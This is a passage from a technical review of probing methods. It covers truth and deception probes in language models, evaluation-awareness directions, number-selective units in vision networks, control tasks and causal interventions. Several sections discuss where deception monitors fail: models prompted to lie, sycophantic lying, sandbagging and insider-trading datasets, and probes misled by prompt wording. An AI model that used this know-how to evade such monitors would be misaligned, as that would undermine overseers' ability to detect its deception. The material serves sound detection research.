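| Llama-3.1-8B, other training settings | gives a constant answer | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | gives a constant answer | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Someone with only the ally-trained probe might have concluded that the models in the first three rows no longer represented the truth. Aliased training does not always produce an inverted probe. The models in the last two rows gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so their answers did not reverse the bit.

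If y is the true bit and s is the prescribed answer, the worked case suggests that the ally-trained probe should invert in layers that code the answer more strongly than the bit. Those are likely to be the late layers, where the model prepares its output. In the models whose probes inverted, the ally-trained probe did read the true bit perfectly at some earlier layers and inverted only later.

The probes trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples, 700 instead of 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The result therefore shows that the true bit was still readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Training probes this way also requires rival trials with known answers, which someone monitoring a new model for deception may not have.

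Another limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu checked this with prompts that made the model infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. For a version of Gemma instructed to deceive, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas the stated bit was already readable at layer 4. The delay suggests the model had computed the bit, but no model in these tests lied reliably about a bit it had to infer.

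### How the wording of a prompt changes the direction

The direction a probe learns can also change when the category stays the same and only the prompt changes. Jayabahu tested 15 system prompts about how to treat rivals on Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on ally trials under one prompt and applied to the other 14 scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials. When Jayabahu trained a new probe for each prompt, the scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000.

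For one prompt, the old probe scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080. Both had been perfect on held-out ally trials, so accuracy on those trials could not have distinguished them. A researcher who used only the new probes could easily have attributed the differences to the model's representation of truth. But an old probe can also do worse than a new one. When Jayabahu applied a probe from the game with a stated bit to the game with an inferred bit, its score fell to 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000.

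Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied how wording affects evaluation awareness, the distinction between tests and ordinary use that Nguyen and colleagues had probed. Noël wrote six wrappers that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then placed the same task text inside each. For each of the 36 pairs of one test wrapper and one ordinary-use wrapper, the direction is the difference between the model's average activity under the two.

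Across ten models, two directions from the same pairing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairings had a similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68°. Using more tasks would therefore make a direction more precise but no less dependent on the wrapper. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all wrappers, 40% was specific to the test wrapper and 32% to the ordinary one. A direction from any single pairing seems to mix a common component with features of that pairing's wording, much as the red-square probe mixes a with b.

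The wording even affected whether larger models appeared more aware of being tested. Noël calculated the correlation between probe score and model size in four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. When the test wrapper stayed the same, the correlation was +0.94 with one ordinary-use wrapper and −0.82 with another. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the slope for a given pairing was similar when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the test prompts. Two earlier studies found trends in opposite directions, and Noël reproduced both signs by changing the wrapper. By Noël's more generous estimate, a fair comparison between models requires about nine wrappers.

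Nguyen and colleagues and both later studies also used the same set of prompts, in which the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones are real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993. A high probe score on this set is therefore weak evidence of awareness, for the same reason as in Devbunova's experiment. Noël's criticism is about the method and doesn't settle whether models represent being tested.

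### Failures that do come from the network

If researchers keep the training data and method the same and transfer still varies between layers or models, the difference must come from the network. This happens with negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that probes trained on affirmative factual statements classified statements of that kind nearly perfectly from layer 4 onwards.

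In that 2026 paper, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10 but transferred well in the middle layers.

The early inversion has the same form as the worked case. "Paris is not the capital of France" is false, but the claim it negates is true. Let y be the truth of the whole statement and s the truth of the claim without "not". Since y and s are identical in affirmative statements and opposite in negated ones, a probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot distinguish them. Its answers on negated statements will be inverted wherever a layer codes s more strongly than y, perhaps because the network has not yet processed "not" at that layer. Jayabahu cites similar evidence from Bürger and colleagues, who found that training on affirmative statements alone mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on negation. Adding negated statements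 to the training data separated the two.

Transfer across negation also differs between models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. Bao and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the weaker models, not to the probes.

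The comparison shows that the models represent the statements differently, but Llama-2-7B could score below 0.5 and still have a truth code common to statements with and without "not". That code may be weaker than the one that reverses with "not". A probe trained on both kinds of statement could test this.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, avoided the problem by training new probes on every altered version of their data. They took four datasets of true and false statements or answers and added typing errors and stray punctuation, negated or translated the text, or changed the word order. They measured how unusual the result was for a model by its perplexity,

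PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)),

where u₁ to u_N are the words or word fragments in the text. Perplexity is high when the model gives each one a low probability in view of those before it.

On a set of simple statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with AUROCs of at least 0.96. Their scores fell as perplexity rose, as did those for the other models and datasets, though at very different rates. On the researchers' scale, where 0 means no decline, the slope was −0.07 for the 4-billion-weight Gemma-3 and −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B. Negation hardly affected the newly trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which suggests that earlier failures across negation came from the probes' training data.

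Each probe was trained on the kind of text it was tested on, so these results concern how well the category can be read from the network, not how well a probe transfers to other text. They are therefore better evidence of a weakness in the network than a failed transfer test would be. The cause of that weakness is less clear. Haller and colleagues conclude that representations of truth depend on how closely a statement resembles the model's training text, but translating statements into French and Spanish lowered the scores sharply without measurably raising perplexity. Typing errors can also make a statement harder to understand, and the model may then fail to represent whether it is true because it hasn't identified the fact being stated.

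### Truth across tasks and domains

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared probes across seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two other models answered the questions, and another language model judged the answers. Each probe predicted whether an answer was correct from the model's activity at the end of that answer. The probes transferred between some sets of factual questions, but poorly between most other pairs.

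The probes' directions showed a similar pattern. Cosine similarity was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions between which the probes transferred well, but below 0.5 for most other pairs. When the researchers forced the probes to use few units, most pairs shared less than 15% of their units. Azizian and colleagues conclude that language models probably have several geometries of truth and that these are irreconcilable.

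Two probes for correctness can be nearly perpendicular even when the layer has a common code for it. For example, correct answers may tend to involve famous names in general-knowledge questions and short calculations in arithmetic. Probes trained separately on the two subjects would then point along a + b₁ and a + b₂, where a is the common code for correctness and b₁ and b₂ are the codes for the accompanying features. If all three codes are perpendicular and b₁ and b₂ are each twice as long as a, the cosine similarity between the probes is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

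Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, make a similar argument. They propose that a model contains general directions for truth alongside ones that work only in some domains, and that a probe trained on one domain may mix them. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also used several datasets of deceptive answers and built two new ones:

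- **Sycophantic lying.** The model first answers a science question by itself. It then receives the question again from a supposed expert who prefers another answer, and it counts as lying if it changes its answer to agree.
- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as a lie.

Probes tested on the same domain they were trained on had AUROCs above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A probe trained on all domains together did well on all of them, so Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist even though a probe trained on one domain can fail on another.

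The change in what the labels mean helps explain the score of 0.28. In the expectation-inverted data, true statements count as lies, so a probe that learned there to treat literal truth as a sign of lying would rank ordinary statements backwards. The joint probe cannot rely on literal truth alone, because it has to rank the same true statement as honest under one prompt and as a lie under another.

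The sycophancy result seems partly due to the network. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the original version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the version trained further as a chat assistant. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar drop. The further training therefore appears to have moved the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of the four kinds of truth.

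Ying and colleagues also object to comparing probes by ordinary cosine similarity, which gives equal weight to directions in which the activity hardly varies. For two probes w_A and w_B, they use

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where Σ is the covariance of the activity in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. For the directions (5, 2) and (1, −1.5), the ordinary cosine is 0.21 in every setting. The correlation between the scores of the group averages is 1 for red squares and blue circles, but −1 for blue squares and red circles.

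The new measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Low cosines like those of Azizian and colleagues can therefore be misleading, but this result explains little about why transfer fails. A probe trained on the test domain ranks that domain's examples almost perfectly, so any other probe whose scores closely follow its scores must also do well. The measure also needs a probe trained on the test domain, so it cannot predict transfer to a domain without labelled examples.

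### A few components that transfer

A probe that uses a whole layer can fit its training data in many ways, since d units are enough to fit any labels on d + 1 examples in general position. Yoo and Skapars (2026, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*) tested whether restricting a probe to part of the layer's activation space improves transfer. They recorded the activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in role-play scenarios that could lead it to deceive, and kept the first 100 principal components of that activity. The first component is the direction in which the activity varies most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to those before it.

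Probes trained directly on each of three other deception datasets, using only these components, scored between 0.869 and 0.950. So the information was available even where the role-play probe failed. Yoo and Skapars then looked for components on which a probe trained on role-play data would transfer to other datasets. In one method, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the score on labelled examples from the test dataset, but still fitted the probe's weights to the role-play data. They selected 8 to 15 components on average this way.

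Since this method uses labels from the test dataset, it shows what is possible rather than how well a probe would do on an unfamiliar kind of deception. The second method used no test data. A language model read the examples that activated each component most and least, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the highest rating twice. The AUROCs on the two harder datasets were:

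| Test dataset | Whole layer | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging (deliberately poor performance) | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On the third dataset the whole-layer probe scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe did not transfer better than the whole layer, so a component's weight in training was a poor guide to how well it would transfer.

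Selection of this kind cannot help when the training set is completely aliased. In the worked case, the first principal component of the training averages lies along (5, 2), and the two groups do not differ on the second. Whichever component the researcher chooses, the training labels never produce the direction (1, −1.5). The role-play data must have contained some examples in which deception and its usual surface features did not fully coincide. The study covers only one model and one training dataset, so it does not show how often this holds.

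### Does joint training combine separate features?

A probe trained on every domain may also succeed because the network has a separate feature for truth in each domain and the probe adds them together. When Ying and colleagues shifted the smaller Llama model's activity along domain-specific directions, most shifts slightly improved its preference for correct answers, while shifting it along the general direction worsened that preference. They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect the model's output.

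A simple model shows how leaving out a domain can test this. Suppose that in domain k, true statements lie on average at g + v_k and false ones at −(g + v_k). The vector g is a code common to all domains, v_k belongs to one domain, and all these vectors are perpendicular. A difference-of-means probe trained equally on n domains points along

n·g + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_n.

In a new domain, the specific code is perpendicular to everything in this sum except itself, and it is not in the sum. Only g can help, and if there is no common code the probe is at chance. With |v_k| = 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 around the averages, and |g| equal to either 0 or 1, the accuracies are:

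| Domains in training | No common code: trained domains | No common code: new domain | Common code: trained domains | Common code: new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 50.0% | over 99.9% | 81.4% |
| 6 | 94.9% | 50.0% | 99.5% | 93.9% |
| 40 | 73.6% | 50.0% | 98.2% | 97.2% |

With six domains, the joint probe does well on the domains it was trained on whether or not they share a code, so its success there is weak evidence of a common code. Testing the probe on a new domain clearly separates the two cases. If there is a common code, transfer also improves as the number of training domains grows, because the domain-specific codes point in different directions while the common parts add up.

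Azizian and colleagues carried out this test in full. They left out each of their seven tasks in turn, trained a probe on the other six, and found that it did substantially worse on the missing task than a probe trained on that task. A more complex classifier, which could send different inputs to different probes, did no better. They also trained one probe on all seven tasks, and it did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. Adding separate features is therefore enough to explain why joint training worked here. But in the simple model, the joint probe is also the sum of the separate ones when a common code exists, so this result does not rule out a common code.

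A network can have a category even if a probe does worse on a task left out of its training than a probe trained on that task. In the model, a probe trained on the left-out domain is over 99.9% accurate, while one trained on six other domains reaches only 93.9%, even though a common code exists. The more relevant comparison is with chance. On tasks left out of training, Azizian and colleagues' probes accepted an average of 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones. A probe with no information about correctness would accept both equally often, so some of that information seems to transfer, though far too little for a reliable detector. Training on more tasks might help. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to other tasks.

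The other studies ran only parts of this test. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples from the domains it was trained on, so their main evidence for a general direction does not rule out a combination of separate ones. Yoo and Skapars tested on entirely different datasets but trained on only one. Jayabahu trained a probe on two of the four templates for inferred bits and reached 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two, but all four required the same kind of comparison. Haller and colleagues trained new probes for each altered dataset, and Noël varied wrappers instead of domains. Bao and colleagues came closer. They trained on simple statements about six topics and report good transfer to exam and trivia questions, but they did not rotate which task was left out.

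The domain left out of training also has to differ from the others in more than its subject. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes for deception on questions about geography, science or history and tested each on the other two subjects. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But the deceptive prompts used the same template in every subject, so a probe that detected only the template would have done equally well. Nyoma notes that a stricter test would train the probe on one format of deception and test it on another.

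## Whether the network computes the category and uses it

Even if a probe transfers to every new colour, wording and domain, the category may have been just as easy to read from the raw input, in which case the network did nothing to make it readable. The network may also represent the category without using it to produce its answers.

### Probes on the input and on random weights

Suppose all squares and circles have the same size and lie in the centre of a black picture, and only their brightness varies. A square covers four corners that a circle leaves black. A linear probe on the pixels can subtract half the brightness of the centre from the brightness of a corner, which gives every square a positive score and every circle a negative one. A probe with these weights transfers perfectly from bright shapes to dim ones. If a probe on the network's fifth layer also transfers perfectly, that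 is not evidence that the first five layers did anything useful. Researchers therefore need to run the same transfer test on the input.

A network can also make a category readable without learning anything. Take two symbols, each coded as +1 or −1, and let the category be "same". No linear probe on the two inputs can separate matching pairs from the others. Now add two units with arbitrary weights, max(0, 0.5x₁ + 0.9x₂) and max(0, −0.7x₁ − 0.4x₂):

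| Pair | First unit | Second unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 (same) | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| −1, −1 (same) | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| +1, −1 (different) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, +1 (different) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A probe that adds the two activities and outputs "same" when the sum is above 0.9 is always right. Two random units do not always make this possible, but a layer with hundreds of them almost always has some weighted sum that works. A second baseline is therefore a probe on the same network with random weights.

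### Control tasks and selectivity

A third baseline measures what the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

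selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They also ran the linear probe on a version of ELMo that kept the trained word codes but combined them across the sentence with random weights:

| Probe and representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
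| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer gains 0.1 points on the real task, but it can memorise nearly all the random tags. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and hardly changed its accuracy.

In the same table, ELMo's second layer beats the layers with random weights by only 0.3 points on the real tags, but this small gap doesn't show that training added nothing. Words are harder to identify from the second layer than from the random layers, so a probe that does about as well there probably relies less on word identity.

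Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" always has the same tag in the control task, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb. Pure memorisation is therefore the best way to learn the control task, which makes the task a poor stand-in for natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes used representations from a random model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and low accuracy may mean only that the layer makes words hard to tell apart.

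A control also addresses only the shortcut that its labels preserve. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success from internal states at different positions in a model's reasoning. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. The real probes' AUROCs were higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

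A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the target property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. In the set of red squares and blue circles, a probe that reads only colour scores 100% on shape. If the control labels come from a coin toss for each picture, a linear probe scores about 50% on new pictures, so the colour probe has high selectivity even though it has not detected shape.

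### Units that respond to number

Number is hard to test because low-level features usually increase with the number of dots in a picture. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a convolutional network to recognise objects in 1.2 million photographs. They then showed it 336 pictures of 1 to 30 dots and recorded the responses of the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer.

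The pictures came in three sets. In one, the dots had random sizes and positions. In another, their total area and density stayed the same regardless of number. In the third, the items had various shapes, and their convex hull (the smallest outline without dents that encloses them all) stayed constant. Nasr and colleagues called a unit number-selective if its activity varied significantly with number (p < 0.01) and neither the set nor its interaction with number had a significant effect.

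By this criterion, 3,601 units (9.6%) were selective. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it, much like neurons in monkeys. The researchers also trained a small network to judge, from these units' activity alone, whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right on 81% of new pairs, where chance is 50%.

These controls leave at least one confound, the total length of the dots' outlines. If n equal dots have a total area A, each has a radius of √(A/πn), and together their outlines measure

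L = n × 2π√(A/πn) = 2√(πAn).

When total area is constant, 30 dots have √30 ≈ 5.5 times as much outline as one dot. In the first set, where the average radius stays the same, they have about 30 times as much. Because outline length rises with number at different rates in the two sets, a unit that responds to outlines should show an effect of the set and fail the criterion, if there are enough pictures to detect the effect.

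Nasr and colleagues used seven pictures for each combination of number and set. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis with more pictures, and the share of selective units fell to about 2% with 20 per combination and to zero with 80. They also tested the same architecture with random weights on seven pictures per combination, and 12.8% of its units were selective. They concluded that the original claim was incorrect.

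The result with random weights undermines the claim that learning to recognise objects produced the selective units. The disappearance of those units in larger samples shows less, because the criterion requires that the set have no significant effect, and with enough pictures even a tiny effect becomes significant. A unit whose variation is 90% due to number and 1% due to the set could pass with few pictures and fail with many. If number affected no unit, only about 1% of them, or 376, should have reached p < 0.01 for number by chance. Many units therefore seem to respond to number or to something that rises with it in all three sets, such as outline length. The larger samples only rule out units that respond to number and nothing else. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) took a better approach in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, choosing stimuli that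 let them measure how much the non-numerical features contribute.

Another group had found number-selective units in untrained networks and drew the opposite conclusion. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the filter weights within each layer of AlexNet. Gwangsu Kim and colleagues published the full study in 2021 and traced the tuning to units whose activity rises or falls steadily with number. KAIST, the group's university, presents the study as evidence that innate abilities can arise without any learning.

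A unit can be tuned to four dots even if neither of its inputs is. Suppose one unit's activity is the smaller of n and 4, where n is the number of dots, and another's is the smaller of 4 and 8 − n. A third unit that adds them has activity 5, 6, 7, 8, 7, 6, 5 for one to seven dots, which peaks at four. The first unit need not count dots, since responding to outline length would work equally well. The same group later reported face-selective units in random networks (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021, *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*).

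Counting selective units may be the wrong approach. In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) replaced the dots with everyday objects and used 16,000 test pictures. In a network trained only to recognise objects, 0.39% of the units were selective, and probes read number poorly from every layer. A network trained on number had even fewer selective units (0.05%), but it recognised number fairly well. On new pictures of familiar objects, its average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was 0.64 out of 1. Number must therefore be readable from patterns across many units. Brandes and colleagues also cite work by Chapalain and colleagues in which excluding the selective units of an object-trained network made number easier to decode.

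Training a network to recognize number does not guarantee that it will represent number independently of object size. Zhang and Wu trained a network to classify pictures of dots by number, with 16 possible numbers, and it scored 95.6% on new pictures of the same kind. When they made the sizes of the objects vary 50% more, accuracy ranged from 95.3% for one object down to 36.3% for 30. They regard this as a failure to learn the abstract notion of number. But under their measure, answering 28 when there are 30 objects is an error, and few people could tell 28 from 30 at a glance. The size of the network's errors would be more informative than how often it is exactly right.

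### Solving puzzles without prior training

Untrained networks can also do well on tasks that seem to need reasoning. In *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, Barak and Loewenstein (2024) gave networks a row of five pictures in which one feature of the shapes, such as their number, size or colour, increased steadily. The other features stayed constant or varied at random. The networks had to choose the next picture from four options.

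"Untrained" here means only that the network had no training before each problem. It started from random weights and took ten learning steps on the five pictures. An encoder Z reduced every picture to a single number, and the steps lowered the average of

(Z(xᵢ) − Z(xᵢ₊₁) + θ)²

over consecutive pictures, where θ is a constant. This score is low when Z changes by the same amount from each picture to the next. The network then chose the option that gave the lowest score as the sixth picture. It was right 58% of the time on average, where chance is 25%.

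Barak and Loewenstein froze parts of the network to find out which ones mattered. Accuracy fell to 30% when the whole encoder was frozen at random values, so random weights alone contributed little. It was 57% when only the convolutional layers were frozen this way. Those layers already carried some information about number, size and colour, and the ten steps amplified whatever changed in order along the row. The researchers had built the rule that a feature should change steadily into the score, so the network did not have to discover it.

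These results rule out the explanation that the network memorised the puzzles. They do not show that it isolated number or size, because the encoder's output also became more strongly correlated with the irrelevant features.

If a network with random weights gives the same result as a trained one, then training on photographs does not explain where the code came from. The random layer still has a common code for number, in the sense that transfer tests use, if a probe can read number from it across changes in size, shape and spacing. Similarly, newborn animals can tell numbers apart, and this counts as an ability even though they were born with it.

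If a test finds the category even in an untrained network, a simple property of the pictures may explain the result, because random filters respond to generic properties such as edges and contrast. The researcher should then look for a property that the test did not vary independently of the category. An untrained network has also learned no task, so it cannot be using the category to perform one.

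### Changing the representation

Trained networks may carry unused categories as well. Meta AI (2020) compares units that respond to one class of image to a car's exhaust, which varies with speed but does not propel the car. Its researchers found that networks can work well even if their units are largely not selective for a class. To test whether a network uses a category, they have to intervene. With squares and circles, an intervention has four steps:

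1. Find how the layer encodes shape, for example by subtracting the average circle from the average square.
2. Subtract this difference from the representation of a square, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Pass the result through the remaining layers and check that the answer changes from "square" to "circle".
4. Check that unrelated outputs, such as the name of the colour, stay the same, and that a random change of equal size does not have the same effect.

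The direction a probe uses to read a category can be the wrong direction to change. In the earlier layer with two units, the code for shape is a = (1, 0) and the code for colour is b = (1.5, 1). Suppose the network's answer depends only on the second unit, which is +1 for red pictures and −1 for blue ones. Subtracting 2a turns the average red square, (2.5, 1), into the average red circle, (0.5, 1). The second unit stays at 1, so the answer does not change, and the researcher correctly concludes that the network does not use shape.

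The probe that reads shape in both colours points along (1, −1.5). Shifting the red square along this direction until the probe's score changes from 1 to −1 produces (1.88, 1.92). The second unit almost doubles because the probe's direction includes a correction for colour, even though the answer does not depend on shape. The shift towards "circle" makes the network answer "square" more strongly, which should alert the researcher. If the angle between a and b were greater than 90°, the answer would move in the expected direction and the error would be easy to miss.

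Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, removed the units that responded most to pictures without dots. This specifically impaired the network's judgement of zero. The impairment is better evidence that the network uses these units to judge zero than their tuning is, because general damage to the network should also have affected other numbers.

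### Four tests for concepts

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) combined transfer tests with interventions. Its tests are based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of concepts, in which complex concepts consist of simpler ones that also cause thoughts and behaviour. The pictures belonged to 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and a clean or fuzzy outline.

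The experiment used five networks. Three were pretrained on ImageNet or as part of CLIP, and the other two were trained only on the new pictures. A linear classifier predicted the class from each network's output representation, and linear probes predicted the layout, shape and outline.

**Grounding** requires that the class a network assigns depend on the features that define that class. Lovering and Pavlick made pictures that differed in one defining feature and matched in everything else, including the size and position of the shapes. The networks classified about 98% of them correctly. When 99% of the training pictures in each class had a colour unique to that class, the pretrained networks still classified 75% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 5.6% expected by chance.

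**Reuse** requires that the same probe detect a feature in new combinations. Probes trained on the layouts of only three classes, which shared a shape and an outline, were right about 75% of the time on other classes, and probes trained on 15 classes did better.

**Modularity** requires that removing one feature leave the others intact. The researchers removed a feature with INLP, which trains a linear classifier to detect the feature and then removes the classifier's direction from the representation. The probes then did poorly on the removed feature and mostly stayed above 75% on the others. Results were less consistent when the probes and INLP were trained on only three classes.

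**Causality** requires that removing layout also affect the class name the classifier gives. Without layout, the classifier should not have been able to distinguish two classes that differ only in layout. All five networks failed this test because the classifier still distinguished the two classes far more often than chance. Repeating the removal did not help because it also damaged the other features.

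The classifier therefore relied on something that the probes did not read. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may store "oval and horizontal" as a unit in addition to "oval" and "horizontal". They looked for a sequence in which earlier layers detect the features and later layers combine them. Probes could read the features at earlier layers than the classes, and the error rates were consistent with this sequence. But until the last layer, the probes and the predicted class labels were mostly wrong on different pictures. This is inconclusive because two classifiers that both guess will also disagree.

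Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that the removal method may be at fault. A probe can stop detecting a feature that is still present. In the two-unit layer, removing the direction (1, −1.5) reduces that probe's score to zero for every picture but leaves 83% of the length of the shape code. The probe would pass the test of modularity, even though another classifier could still use shape. The full title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the general claim that "single-direction ablation is not a necessity test". Training a new probe after the removal would show whether the feature was gone.

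This test is also limited for the three pretrained networks, because the researchers themselves trained the classifier that named the classes. It therefore compares two ways of reading a fixed representation and does not examine answers that those networks had learned to give.

### Requiring transfer and control together

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) requires a truth probe to pass several tests. The probe must work on new statements from its own dataset (correlation) and on other datasets (generalisation). Shifting the model's activity along the probe's direction must change the output (manipulation), and the change must mainly affect the words that bear on truth (locality).

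The study tested 16 open models, with about 3 to 14 billion weights, on three datasets of statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were about invented things, such as the city of "Staakess", which the models could not have learned about. The probe had to label these "neither" instead of "true" or "false".

For the intervention, they cut off each statement before the word that makes it true, as in "The city of Riga is in". They shifted the model's activity along the probe's direction, once forwards and once backwards, and recorded the change Δ in the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. The effect specific to the correct ending is

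β = (Δ⁺correct − Δ⁻correct) − (Δ⁺random − Δ⁻random),

where + and − mark the two directions of the shift. If the shifts change the correct ending by +0.8 and −0.6 and the random one by +0.5 and −0.5, then β = 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4. The subtraction removes any effect that the shift has on all words alike.

To compare models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided the size of β by the variation that their statistical model left unexplained. Pooled over all 48 combinations of model and dataset, the effect at the strongest shift was 0.439 for their own probe, sAwMIL, which examines every word of a statement. It was 0.411 for TTPD, an earlier probe by Bürger and colleagues, and 0.155 for a probe that uses the difference between average true and false statements. TTPD steered the models almost as well as sAwMIL but sorted statements much less reliably, both in its own dataset and in others. Savcisens and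 Eliassi-Rad conclude that only sAwMIL's directions are robust, transferable and causally relevant.

The comparison favours sAwMIL in one respect. It was trained on all three kinds of statement, while TTPD and the difference probe were trained only on true and false ones and could label a statement "neither" only when their output did not single out one answer. This difference does not affect the intervention, but the measure of the intervention's effect has two weaknesses. It uses the absolute value of β, so a direction that made correct endings less likely when it should have made them more likely would score just as high. It also compares a correct ending, "Latvia", with a random one that is not a country, so a direction that favoured countries in general could pass. A test against "Estonia" would reveal this.

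### States the network never enters

In all these experiments, an intervention can produce activity that no input would cause, and the network's response may then be weak evidence of how it normally works. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, h − 5), where h normally lies between −2.5 and 2.5 and is higher for squares. The unit outputs zero for every real picture. If a researcher adds 6 to h, the unit becomes active for squares and can change the answer, although the network never normally uses shape in this way.

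The objection weakens negative results more than positive ones. A strange state can easily disrupt the network or fail to have the expected effect, but it is less likely to change only the output that the category predicts. The silent unit shows that this can still happen. Random changes of equal size help detect general disruption, and smaller shifts are less likely to leave the normal range. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that their effect grew with the size of the shift, as a real effect should, but the objection applies most strongly to their figures for the largest shift.

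Another reply is to insert activity that the network has produced itself. Causal abstraction uses this method to test a whole hypothesis about the computation. The researcher writes down a simple model of the computation, such as "find the shape, ignore the colour, name the shape", then copies the part that supposedly encodes shape from the network's representation of a blue circle into its representation of a red square. The simple model predicts that the network will now answer "circle". The researcher repeats this for many pairs of pictures and counts how often the network gives the predicted answer.

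Activity copied from one picture into another can still form a combination that never occurs normally. In the earlier notation, a is the shape code common to both colours, b is the colour code, and c is the part of the shape code that reverses with colour. The average red circle is −a + b − c. The shape part of a blue circle is −a + c, so copying it into a red picture gives −a + b + c, which differs from the average red circle by 2c. The result is normal only if c is zero, which is also when the abstraction score for shape is 1. In Lepori and colleagues' interventions on CLIP, codes whose individual numbers all lay in the usual range rarely had the expected effect, which suggests that combinations matter in practice.
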